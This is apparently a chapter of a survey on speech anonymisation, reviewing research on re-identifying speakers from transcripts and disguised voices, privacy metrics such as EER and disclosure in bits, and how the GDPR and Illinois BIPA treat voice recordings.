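In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) built a text-only version of the VoicePrivacy attacker. They added a layer to BERT, a language model pre-trained on written text, to reduce each utterance to a vector of 192 numbers. They trained the model to identify the readers of LibriSpeech passages from the correct transcripts, which are all that a perfect voice disguise would leave. For each test speaker, they averaged the vectors of several reference utterances and compared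 the average with the vector of each new utterance.

The equal error rate (EER) averaged about 35% but varied widely between speakers. It was below 20% for 4 of the 29 speakers in one set of recordings and 6 of the 29 in another, and for one speaker it was only 1.6%. The researchers traced this speaker's matches to religious words such as "church", "Vatican" and "heretics". Another speaker, with an EER of 16.8%, kept reading about meat and salad. The model did no better than guessing for a third speaker, who had some passages about regiments and officers but many without them.

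The speakers were reading audiobooks aloud, so the words were not their own. The model had recognised books, such as a church history or a cookery book. The 35% therefore points to a problem with the test recordings and is not evidence of how well people's own wording identifies them.

*Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, published in January 2026, examines this problem with a cascade that passes on only text. The attacker retrained a full-sized ECAPA-TDNN recogniser on the synthetic speech and reached an EER of 34.8% on LibriSpeech. An earlier test of a text-only cascade had found an EER of 48.2%, using the challenge's recogniser, which had half as many channels. The larger network had apparently learned to identify speakers by their vocabulary.

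The easiest person to identify, with an EER of 7.9%, was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, a book from 1899. Gaznepoglu and colleagues' text model had also identified this reader easily, with an EER of 4.1%. Across all the readers, those whose texts had a more unusual mix of speech sounds tended to be easier to identify (a correlation of 0.59).

The paper then repeated the test on EdAcc, a collection of spontaneous conversations between people with varied accents, who choose their own words.

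| Test speech | Recogniser's training speech | EER, original voice | EER, text-only cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 0.4% | 34.8% |
| EdAcc | Audiobooks | 6.5% | 45.9% |
| EdAcc | Audiobooks and EdAcc | 3.0% | 43.3% |

Most of the leakage disappears when people aren't reading from distinctive books. The rest may be partly regional. Irish, American and Jamaican speakers had EERs of about 42% when the attacker compared them with everyone, but above 47% when it compared them only with people who shared their accent. Their vocabulary seems to have helped the attacker identify their group, but not the individual. Some of these groups had very few members, so the pattern is tentative.

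However, the EdAcc test probably understates the risk that wording will identify a speaker. The attacker compared single utterances with a speaker's reference recordings, using a recogniser that processed sound and did not model grammar or meaning. A model that reads whole conversations has much more information about a speaker's wording.

The LibriSpeech result also changes how to read the scores of anonymisation systems. Against the larger recogniser, a system with an EER of 35% may hide the voice as completely as a text-only cascade does. According to Miao and colleagues, the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge still measures privacy on audiobooks in all four of its languages, so some of the failures it attributes to the voice may occur because the words of the book identify the speaker.

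### Telephone calls between strangers

The Fisher collection is a better test of personal wording. It contains 11,699 telephone calls, each about ten minutes long, between strangers discussing an assigned topic. Many people took part in several calls. In *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023) used the human transcripts to test whether models could determine if two conversation sides came from the same person. They removed each speaker's first five utterances because people introduced themselves there, and the names helped the models.

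Topic can mislead such a test, just as books do. Two calls by a dog owner may look alike only because both are about dogs. The researchers therefore made three sets of pairs. The first had no restriction on topic. In the second, same-speaker pairs came from calls on different topics and different-speaker pairs from calls on the same topic. The third kept those same-speaker pairs, but each different-speaker pair was the two sides of a single call, where both people discussed the same things in the same order.

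Each score below is the probability that a model rates a random same-speaker pair as more alike than a random different-speaker pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | What it compares | No topic control | Same assigned topic | Same call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANgrams | Sequences of four characters | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| SBERT | Mainly meaning | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| CISR | Mainly style | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
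| LUAR | Style and meaning | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

SBERT did worse than guessing on the harder sets because it matched transcripts by topic rather than by speaker. The style model's performance hardly changed, so personal style survives a change of subject, but it is a fairly weak signal. People in conversation also tend to adopt each other's way of talking, which may make two speakers on the same call especially hard to tell apart.

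Further training on the same kinds of pairs raised LUAR's score on the hardest set to 0.89 and SBERT's to 0.94. Aggazzotti and colleagues suspect that the models learned a pattern specific to this set. Pairs with many nouns in common usually came from different people, so a model could learn to treat shared vocabulary as evidence against a match. An attacker could not rely on that pattern outside the experiment.

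### Why transcription errors don't hide the speaker

Most organisations store automatic transcripts, which contain errors. In their later study of Fisher, Aggazzotti and colleagues found that more errors did not make speakers harder to identify. They ran five speech recognisers with word error rates between 14% and 32%. With the topic controlled, LUAR scored between 0.67 and 0.74 on the output, compared with 0.71 on the human transcripts.

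Transcription errors may even help identify speakers. One speaker pronounced "soap operas" unusually, and a recogniser transcribed it as something closer to the sound than to the words. If it does this consistently, the transcript keeps a trace of the person's pronunciation. The researchers also ran a German recogniser on the English calls. Its output was mostly nonsense, with a word error rate of 90%, but the authorship models still distinguished speakers about as well as before, probably because the recogniser garbled each speech habit in a consistent way.

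They then masked every noun, name, main verb, adjective and adverb, about 60% of the words and far more than redacting names would remove. LUAR's score on the human transcripts rose by 0.08 because it could no longer confuse topic with speaker, and the score of a second model that focuses on style barely changed. Fillers and function words such as "so", "the" and "because" were enough to tell speakers apart.

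In a more extreme test, the researchers replaced every word with the same word, so that only the number of words in each utterance remained. The models still scored about 0.67 on average. The score fell to about 0.57 with another set of transcripts that divided the conversations differently, so part of this effect comes from the transcribers' conventions. The score fell to chance when they cut all utterances to ten words.

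### More utterances, better matches

A short utterance such as "yeah, I suppose so" could come from anyone. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy improved as the number of utterances per speaker rose from 25 to 75, then levelled off. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (July 2026) tested smaller amounts, using a version of LUAR trained on Fisher transcripts of other people. The attacker had to match undisguised reference calls with calls that Stream-Voice-Anon had disguised. A speech recogniser transcribed both.

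| Utterances on each side | EER, words only | EER, sound only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.3% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| 15 | 26.5% | 39.3% |

Fifteen utterances amount to roughly a minute of talk if they average about ten words each. Without access to the voice, the text model beat the acoustic attacker every time, and its lead grew as utterances were added. However, the acoustic attacker had not trained on disguised speech, and one that had would do far better. Results were similar when the topic was controlled, so topic does not explain the matches.

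Words and sound also complement each other in identifying speakers. When the reference calls had gone through the same disguise, the text model had an EER of 28.2% with 15 utterances, and a model that used both words and sound had 22.6%. Keeping disguised audio therefore exposes the speaker to both attacks, instead of only the text attack that a transcript allows.

### Rewriting the transcript

Since masking names leaves the style intact, another defence is to paraphrase everything. The helpline caller's sentence might become, "I told Anna not to visit the clinic in York every week." This version replaces the real names with invented ones and shortens the sentence from 26 words to 12. It removes the filler, the repeated "I says", the "blessed" and the closing tag, but also the day of the appointment and the caller's exasperation. Anyone who knows that the caller has a friend with weekly clinic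 visits can still recognise the situation.

Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, built this step into a cascade, where a language model rewrites Whisper's transcript before a synthesiser turns it into speech. They prompted the model to condense the content, change the length of the utterances and replace personal details with fictional ones. GPT-5 and the small open model Gemma-3-4B rewrote blocks of about 16 utterances or 300 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which gave them enough context to interpret a short reply and let them merge utterances or drop an "uh-huh". A third model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each utterance separately.

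The test used Fisher pairs with the topic controlled, comparing an original call with a rewritten one. When the cascade changed only the voice, an authorship model could still match speakers, and it did better with more utterances. Paraphrasing reduced its performance to around chance, and more utterances then helped little. Rewriting one utterance at a time protected speakers least, probably because it kept the structure of the conversation.

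A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Author attribution as a privacy adversary*, reached a similar conclusion using five collections of transcripts. Masking names and other entities gave no meaningful protection, but paraphrasing with a language model cut the attacker's performance on conversations by more than half.

Paraphrasing loses some of the meaning. Aggazzotti and colleagues aligned each paraphrase with its original, in order, and measured how similar the matched utterances were in meaning. Identical transcripts would score 1. Paraphrases from very small language models that failed to follow the instructions scored around 0.5, so 0.5 is a more realistic minimum than 0.

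| Paraphraser | Similarity in meaning | Average utterance length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original transcript) | 1 | 9.4 tokens |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 5.6 tokens |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 9.8 tokens |
| Gemma-3-4B, cautious version | 0.64 | 7.6 tokens |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 7.8 tokens |

Even the best score is only about halfway between a failed paraphrase and a perfect copy. Some of the loss is deliberate, because GPT-5 shortened utterances by about 40%, but the researchers warn that sarcasm and nuance may also be lost. The paraphrases might be acceptable for counting the reasons people call a helpline, but they would be a poor basis for studying depression or dementia, where word choice and hesitations can be symptoms.

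Among the paraphrasers, GPT-5 preserved the meaning best, but using it means sending the unprotected transcript to an outside company. Gemma can run on the organisation's own computers, but it loses more of the meaning.

The "around chance" result may also not last, because the attacker had never trained on paraphrased calls. Voice disguises that looked almost perfect against attackers that had not trained on them often failed once the attackers retrained. A language model may also leave patterns in its paraphrases that depend on its input, and Aggazzotti and colleagues expect informed attackers to do better.

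### Short clips and long conversations

Keeping only the transcript of a short clip protects the speaker well, provided that the words don't reveal who they are. The text attacker had an EER of 38% with five utterances in the telephone tests, and the acoustic attacker had an EER above 43% with single utterances from EdAcc, so an attacker with only a sentence or two would mostly be guessing.

In a long conversation, however, the danger depends on how many people could have been the speaker. Suppose the attacker has 15 utterances and uses the threshold that gives the 26.5% EER. If there are ten suspects, one of whom is the speaker, the attacker accepts the right person about 73% of the time, along with two or three of the other nine on average. That could be enough for an employer trying to identify which member of a small team made a complaint. In a search through 1,000 other people, the same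 threshold would produce about 265 false matches, so the wording would reduce the number of candidates but could not identify the speaker.

The risk is higher when an attacker has several conversations by the same person. In the Aalto thesis, models re-identified people they had not trained on from as few as five transcripts each, with a best F1 score of 0.87 averaged over speakers. Both topic and style contributed to this, and a customer who keeps calling about the same problem repeats both. If an organisation files its transcripts by customer number, the attacker doesn't have to work out which ones belong to the same person.

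## Measuring how much identity remains

An equal error rate (EER) measures how often one particular attacker makes mistakes. A figure near 50% may mean that a disguise works, or only that the attacker's recogniser was weak or badly trained. The EER also averages over many speakers and usually covers one disguised utterance at a time, although a real attacker may have dozens.

### One disguise, several attackers

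The vector quantisation system from Champion's thesis was the best baseline in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025) tested the system against attackers at all three levels of knowledge and with different recognisers.

| Attacker | Recogniser | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Challenge's standard ECAPA-TDNN | 49.1% |
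| Lazy-informed | Challenge's standard ECAPA-TDNN | 48.7% |
| Semi-informed | Challenge's standard ECAPA-TDNN | 34.3% |
| Semi-informed | ECAPA-TDNN with better training | 31.6% |
| Semi-informed | WavLM | 22.5% |

The disguise is the same in every row. Retraining the standard recogniser on disguised speech lowered the EER by 14 points, and switching to WavLM lowered it by another 12.

Part of the protection measured in 2024 came from poor training of the standard recogniser, which Bakari and colleagues found did not learn properly under the challenge's official settings. They improved it by making the training steps ten times smaller, doubling the number of passes through the data, and starting from a recogniser trained on the much larger VoxCeleb collections. WavLM did better still, probably because it had learned from far more speech and combines information over longer stretches, which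 helps it detect rhythm and accent.

An attacker who knows more does not always do better. Against T10-2, the codec system with mismatched training and test data, the semi-informed WavLM attacker had an EER of 32.2%. A lazy-informed attacker using a WavLM model trained on speech from a different voice converter did better, with an EER of 14.4%. Training on the mismatched data may have made the better-informed attacker less accurate.

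*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. Nobody can try every attacker, so a measured equal error rate (EER) can overstate the protection but not understate it. Kim and colleagues point out that EERs from the 2024 and 2026 challenges are not directly comparable for the same reason.

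### The first Attacker Challenge

The VoicePrivacy organisers launched a competition in late 2024 to find stronger attackers. The targets were seven systems from the 2024 challenge, three of them baselines and four submitted by participants. Teams received the disguised test recordings, along with original and disguised versions of both a large training set and reference recordings of 29 speakers. They also received a description of each system and, where available, its software. For each test recording and reference speaker, they returned a score for how likely the recording was to be of that speaker. Forty-one teams registered, and 11 submitted results.

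The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the system, a reduction of 25% to 44% relative to the standard attacker's EER. The attacker that did best against six of the seven systems started from a recogniser trained on ordinary voices. Its developers kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones on disguised speech, a technique called low-rank adaptation. This preserves what the recogniser learned from ordinary voices, whereas the standard attacker was trained only on a single collection of audiobooks.

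A different team broke T8-5, the random mixture of a cascade and nearest-neighbour conversion. That team trained its recogniser on a mixture of datasets, hid parts of the input so that it would not depend on any one cue, and used a trained statistical comparison instead of cosine similarity. Another team used voice conversion to make the disguised voices more uniform before comparing them.

Tomashenko and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 challenge found that systems that had reached its 40% privacy category dropped to the 20% category, and that the ranking changed. The organisers still credited the best systems with moderate protection because their EERs remained above 25%. But by August 2025, Bakari and colleagues' WavLM attacker had lowered the EER of every system except T10-2 to between 14.5% and 24.1%.

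### An attack that needs no training

An attacker who knows how the anonymisation software works can sometimes exploit that knowledge directly, instead of training a recogniser to detect what identity remains. Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization*, used this approach against the early baseline that averages 100 x-vectors drawn at random from the 200 farthest from the speaker's own.

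The attacker has a disguised recording and ordinary recordings of 29 suspects. The attacker puts each suspect's speech through the same anonymisation software, computes an x-vector from each result, and picks the suspect whose x-vector is closest to that of the disguised recording. This works because the software averages 100 x-vectors drawn at random from the 200 farthest from the original voice. Two recordings of one person produce nearly the same 200, so their averages are similar despite the random draw.

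The table gives the share of speakers that the attack identified from recordings other than those used for the disguise. Guessing would be right 3.4% of the time. For the last column, Bauer and colleagues gave every recording the same pitch and content features, so that only the new x-vector differed.

| New x-vector | Untrained attack | Trained classifier | Untrained attack, same pitch and content |
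|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 from the 200 farthest | 76.3% | 19.6% | 93% |
| Average of 100 from the 200 nearest | 77.6% | 20.2% | 93.1% |
| Average of 100 random voices | 46.3% | 18% | 3.5% |
| One random voice | 11.2% | 14.6% | 3.4% |

The speaker's identity leaks in two ways. Choosing the new voice by its distance from the old one reveals the speaker even when everything else is identical. Choosing at random removes that leak, but the pitch and content features still identify many speakers. These features probably reveal the most when the new voice is an average of 100 random voices, because that average is almost the same every time and so varies too little to mask differences in pitch and content.

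The attack was also much better than chance at detecting when the speaker was not among the suspects. It took about two minutes of computing after the disguising step, while training the challenge's recogniser can take ten hours.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker because the software gave each person one new voice for all their utterances, whereas the 2024 challenge required systems to treat every utterance independently. The trained classifier used for comparison was also weak, identifying only 70.1% of speakers from undisguised speech. The study shows that x-vector averaging disguises voices poorly, but not that untrained attacks beat the best trained ones.

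### People and groups behind the average

Suppose ten people use a voice disguise. If an attacker has an error rate of 50% for eight of them and 0% for the other two, the average is 40%. It would also be 40% if everyone had the same moderate protection. (An actual EER uses one threshold for all speakers, so the calculation is less simple, but the same problem arises.)

Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, looked for such differences among 4,949 people from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. They used linkability in a different sense from the score that Champion reports. Here, an attempt succeeds if the disguised recording x of speaker i is more similar to that speaker's reference y(i) than to anyone else's:

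s(x, y(i)) > max s(x, y(j)), over all other speakers j,

where s is the cosine similarity. Linkability is the share of attempts that succeed. They made 55 attempts per speaker, with between 21 and 22,024 reference speakers to choose from, and repeated this for 18 combinations of anonymisation system, attacker and amount of speech.

Speakers tended to be linked to their own recordings either every time or never, with many in each group. But which speakers were easiest to link changed with the conditions. Only five were among the easiest in all 18 combinations of conditions, while 87% were among the easiest at least once. Dufour and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the attacker, the disguise and the amount of speech, not just on the voice.

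The voice itself still affects who is easiest to identify, though. Each list of the easiest speakers covers about a quarter of the people, so two random lists would share about 14% of the names that appear on either. The actual overlap was about 29% when only the anonymisation system changed and about 39% when only the attacker changed. An operator therefore cannot make a permanent list of the people at risk, but some people are more exposed than others across different attacks.

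Differences between groups are harder to measure because the attacker's training data can create them. Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026), in *VoxAnon*, built training and test sets with speakers balanced by gender, age, accent and pitch. They tested four attackers on undisguised speech and on speech from three anonymisation systems. When they trained the attackers on randomly chosen speakers, most of whom were men, men were easier to identify than women in 12 of the 16 combinations. Balanced training reduced this to about half. The original result therefore came from the mostly male training data at least as much as from any weakness in the anonymisation.

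Balanced training did not remove every difference. High-pitched voices were the easiest of three pitch groups to identify in 11 of the 12 combinations with disguised speech, and American accents were the easiest of four accent groups in 10. With the codec language model, the EER was between 12.4% and 19.7% for American accents and between 23.8% and 29.4% for English accents. These gaps are large, but each accent group had only 12 or 13 test speakers, so a single unusual person would account for about 8% of a group's same-speaker pairs.

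### Few speakers, all reading aloud

The 2024 challenge was similarly limited because it measured privacy with only 29 enrolled speakers, who supplied all 997 same-speaker pairs. Each speaker accounts for an average of about 34 pairs, or 3.4% of the total, and the group is too small to contain many rare kinds of voice. A leading score might therefore depend on which speakers the organisers chose.

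The recordings were also clean English audiobooks. Tomashenko and colleagues list what this leaves out, including spontaneous speech, children, people with speech disorders, noise, echo and telephone compression. The test could understate the risk because reading aloud suppresses conversational habits that might identify a speaker. It could also overstate the risk, because clean recordings lack the noise that can interfere with an attack, and the books' distinctive vocabulary helps the attacker in a way that ordinary conversation may not. An EER from such a test is useful for comparing systems but poorly predicts the risk to a particular helpline's callers.

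### How weak clues add up

Even a reliable EER for single utterances is a poor guide to how easily someone can be identified from a year of calls stored by an organisation. Suppose an attacker has a series of disguised utterances from one unknown caller, and has a suspect in mind. Another 10,000 people are each as likely to be the caller, so the odds that it is the suspect start at 1 to 10,000. For each utterance, the attacker's software decides whether the voice matches the suspect's.

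If the software has an EER of e, it reports a match with probability 1 − e when the suspect is the caller and with probability e when somebody else is. A match therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/e, and a failure to match divides them by the same number. This factor is the likelihood ratio, LR. If the decisions are independent, the logarithms add up:

ln(odds after n utterances) = ln(1/10,000) + ln LR(1) + … + ln LR(n).

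At an EER of 5%, each match multiplies the odds by 19. Three matches bring them to 0.7 to 1, and a fourth to 13 to 1. Some decisions will be wrong, so when the suspect really is the caller, each utterance adds on average

g = (1 − 2e) · ln((1 − e)/e).

The odds become even when the sum has risen by ln(10,000), or 9.21, which takes about 9.21/g utterances. The table applies this formula to several error rates, including three EERs that different attackers achieved against the vector quantisation system.

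| EER | Average gain per utterance, g | Utterances needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.65 | 4 |
| 22.5% (semi-informed, WavLM) | 0.68 | 14 |
| 34.3% (semi-informed, standard recogniser) | 0.20 | 46 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 114 |
| 48.7% (lazy-informed, standard recogniser) | 0.001 | About 6,800 |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

An EER of 40%, which qualified for the challenge's highest privacy category, would give good protection to someone who sends a single voice message. It might not protect someone who makes several long calls, because the 114 utterances needed to identify them could amount to ten or twenty minutes of talk. Against the same disguise, retraining the standard recogniser on disguised speech reduces the number of utterances needed from thousands to 46, and a retrained WavLM recogniser needs 14.

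Assuming that utterances are independent overstates how much evidence the attacker has. If the suspect sounds like the real caller, the software will probably make the same mistake on every utterance, and repeating it adds no evidence. A cold or a poor microphone can likewise cause repeated failures to match. A hundred sentences from one call may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred from different days.

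In another respect, the calculation underestimates the attacker, because yes-or-no decisions discard the degree of similarity. In their per-speaker study, Dufour and colleagues instead averaged the embeddings of several utterances. With one utterance, linkability was close to 0 for most speakers. With five, it was 1 for most speakers, meaning that every attempt linked them correctly, even with 22,024 people to choose from. They attacked the vector quantisation system and the phoneme cascade, so evidence can accumulate even faster than the table suggests. However, Common Voice volunteers may record many sentences in similar conditions, which could make them easier to link than callers using different telephones.

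### Ranking the suspects

Many attackers want a shortlist of suspects and do not need a yes-or-no decision. The ranked-candidate hit rate measures how useful such a list would be. It is the share of disguised recordings for which the right speaker appears among the k closest candidates:

hit rate at k = (recordings with the right speaker in the top k) / (all recordings).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this measure to evaluate five live anonymisation systems from a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for telephone conversations by 223 native speakers of American English. The EERs in the table cover three recognisers and two artificial voices per speaker.

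| System | Method | EER | Right speaker first | Right speaker in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | Noise added to wav2vec 2.0 vectors | 34–37% | 12.3% | 45.1% |
| RASP | Disentanglement | 30–42% | 3.0% | 24.9% |
| Baseline | Nearest-neighbour conversion | 32–39% | 3.0% | 24.8% |
| SHADOW | Codec language model | 43–46% | 0.9% | 11.4% |
| PHORTRESS | Synthesis from estimated mouth movements | 47–51% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
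| Random guessing | None | 50% | 0.5% | 21.5% |

VOXLET and the baseline had almost the same average equal error rate (EER), about 35%, but in a search VOXLET ranked the right speaker first four times as often. The EER depends on how the bulk of same-speaker and different-speaker scores overlap, while a search depends on whether the right person scores higher than everyone else.

The 45% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because random guessing would reach 21.5%. The candidates were apparently separate recordings, about 13 per speaker, so a list of 50 had many chances to include one from the right person. The attack did worse than random guessing in the top 50 against SHADOW and PHORTRESS. These systems may consistently move a voice away from the original, and an attacker who noticed this could rule out the closest candidates.

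These attackers compared disguised speech with ordinary recordings and did not retrain their recognisers, so a well-prepared attacker would probably identify speakers more often. *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with more speakers, included native speakers of Spanish and Hindi talking in English. After VOXLET's disguise, the right speaker still ranked first 23% or 27% of the time, depending on the recogniser. PHORTRESS kept this below 2%, but its word error rate was 70%, so much of its privacy may come from making the speech hard to understand.

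Seo and colleagues also tested whether a linear formula could relate the disguised embeddings to the originals. An attacker with both versions of some people's speech could learn such a formula and apply it to other speakers. In the 2025 study, the average correlation along the ten best-matching directions was 0.88 for the baseline and 0.63 for VOXLET, compared with 0.46 for randomly paired recordings. By this measure the baseline leaks more, although VOXLET's speakers were easier to find in a search.

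Another measure is singling out, which an attacker can do without learning a name. *VoxTubeS* (2026) counts how often a reference recording matches exactly one disguised conversation above a preset threshold. It repeats the test with conversations of 1, 3 and 30 utterances and groups of 20, 100 and 1,000 people, because results may differ with conversation length and group size.

### Counting disclosure in bits

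A hit rate of 10% is harmless if there are ten suspects and serious if there are a million. Similarity Rank Disclosure allows for this by measuring how much a ranked list reduces the attacker's uncertainty. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) introduced the measure. If there are N possible speakers and the right one appears at rank j with probability p(j), the disclosure is

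D(j) = log₂(N · p(j)) bits.

With 40 speakers, an attacker who guesses at random ranks the right speaker first one time in 40, so D(1) is 0. For an attacker who always ranks the right speaker first, D(1) is log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. Each bit is equivalent to halving the number of equally likely suspects.

Chandra and colleagues applied the measure to 40 speakers from the 2024 challenge's test recordings, using recognisers retrained on disguised speech. T8-5 and T10-2 had almost identical EERs, at 40.9% and 40.8%. But the right speaker came first in 4.6% of cases with T8-5 and 69.4% with T10-2, which gives disclosures of 0.88 and 4.79 bits.

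Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2's reference recordings kept the original speakers' voices. If so, the official test compared undisguised references with disguised test recordings, and this mismatch made speakers harder for the attacker to identify. Chandra and colleagues avoided the mismatch by pooling all the recordings before dividing them into references and tests. The low privacy they found may therefore reflect undisguised recordings in the pool as well as weaknesses in the disguise. Either way, the EER of 40.8% was misleading.

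Disclosure measured in bits still depends on the choice of attacker. For the vector quantisation system, the largest disclosure was 0.53 bits with a recogniser trained on ordinary speech and 1.60 bits with one retrained on disguised speech. The maximum possible disclosure also depends on the size of the group. It is 5.3 bits for 40 speakers, whereas singling out one person among a million takes about 20 bits.

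### Age, sex and accent after the disguise

An attacker who cannot recognise the speaker may still be able to infer traits. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson point out in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* that a combination of traits can narrow the set of possible speakers. If half of a helpline's 1,000 callers are women, a fifth are over 60 and a twentieth have a South Asian accent, only about five people will have all three traits, assuming the traits are unrelated. Even wrong guesses can help, because if software consistently classifies one young caller as an old man, an attacker can use that mistake to link the caller's recordings.

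In *Beyond EER*, Seo and colleagues used a publicly available classifier, VoxProfile, to infer traits from disguised speech. The scores in the table run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. For sex, the score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen woman's recording as more female than a randomly chosen man's. The accent groups were North American, Romance and South Asian.

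| Speech | Sex | Age group | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| SHADOW | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| RASP | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| VOXLET | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PHORTRESS | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

SHADOW made speakers hard to identify but left their sex almost as easy to detect as before. A developer may want to preserve sex, since a woman's words in a man's voice could confuse listeners, but knowing it halves the number of possible speakers in a group balanced by sex. The results for age are only weak evidence of protection. The systems seem to hide it well, but the classifier judged age poorly even from the original recordings, so a better one might recover more.

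The Soft Biometric Leakage Score, introduced by Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, combines such results into one number between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more privacy:

score = 0.4 · A + 0.4 · B + 0.2 · G.

A measures how close the classifier is to guessing. For each trait, leakage is (score − 0.5)/0.5, and A is 1 minus the average leakage. B is high when the predicted labels carry little information about the true ones, so consistent mistakes by the classifier also lower it. G depends on how well the system protects the worst-protected group, such as adult men, and how evenly it protects different groups.

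For SHADOW, the leakage is 0.91 for sex and 0.08 for age, so A is about 0.50. B is 0.78 and G is 0.40, which gives a total of 0.59. The original speech scores 0.46 and PHORTRESS 0.92. SHADOW leaves its speakers' sex almost fully exposed, but its total is still middling because averaging sex with age halves the effect of that leakage. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, but the first and last places stayed the same when they tried other weights.

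The results of the two NIST studies also conflict. Both studies used VoxProfile and the same number of recordings from the same 223 speakers, but SHADOW scored 0.87 in 2025 and 0.54 in 2026. In 2025, the classifier was barely better than chance at identifying the sex of SHADOW's speakers, with a score of 0.54. The systems or the classifier may have changed between the studies, so a privacy claim about traits should include the version of each.

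## Voice recordings and voiceprints in law

An organisation's legal duties to the people in its recordings depend largely on whether anyone could identify them from what it keeps. In the European Union, almost any recording of a voice is personal data, and stricter rules apply when software uses the voice to establish who is speaking. Illinois regulates voiceprints, and the main US health-privacy rule lists voice prints among the details to remove from patient data, but neither defines the term.

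### Personal data and biometric data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Identification can be indirect, for example through an identification number or physical features. A recording that doesn't contain a name is therefore still personal data if a company can trace the file to a customer's account or match the voice to another recording.

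Biometric data is a narrower category. Under Article 4(14), it must result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and it must allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Under the regulation's recitals (its introductory notes), a photograph is biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. By the same reasoning, a plain recording is not biometric data, but a speaker embedding computed from it usually is.

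Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A bank that checks callers against stored embeddings therefore needs an exception. A company that computes the same embeddings only to separate the caller's words from the employee's in a transcript probably holds biometric data too, but Article 9 does not restrict that use until the company starts recognising callers.

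The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidelines on voice assistants in 2021. The guidelines describe voice data as inherently biometric, which is broader than the definition in the regulation, but they too apply the Article 9 restriction only when the data is used to identify someone. They recommend that assistants create, store and match voice templates on the user's device. Providers who want to anonymise recordings instead of deleting them should first check that the voice itself can no longer be identified, so bleeping out names is not enough.

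### When a recording counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the holder of the information or anyone else has a means of identifying that person, such as singling them out from a group, and is reasonably likely to use it. Relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a method does not count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

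An undisguised voice fails this test in most circumstances, since speaker recognition software is widely available and needs only a few seconds of speech. A disguised voice is harder to judge. In 2014 the European regulators named three risks to check: singling someone out, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about them. Linkability scores and equal error rates help measure the first two, but the law doesn't specify what scores are good enough. Speech that a company disguised years earlier can also stop passing the test as attacks improve.

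Whether data is personal may also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The court held that such data can be personal for the sender, who can link the codes to names, without being personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to do so. The sender must still tell the people concerned who will receive their data.

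Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to Article 4(1) in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went further than the court had. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

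Even under the proposed definition, a company could not make a recording anonymous for a contractor just by replacing the caller's name with a code, because the contractor could compare the caller's voice with a video on social media. A typed comment, by contrast, may reveal little about its author once the name is removed. The company would have a much stronger argument that the recording is anonymous if it disguised the voice before sharing it.

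### What the Illinois statute requires

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 applies to private organisations. It covers "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also covers "biometric information", which is information based on an identifier and used to identify an individual.

Before collecting such data, a company must tell people in writing that it will do so, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the original purpose has ended or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

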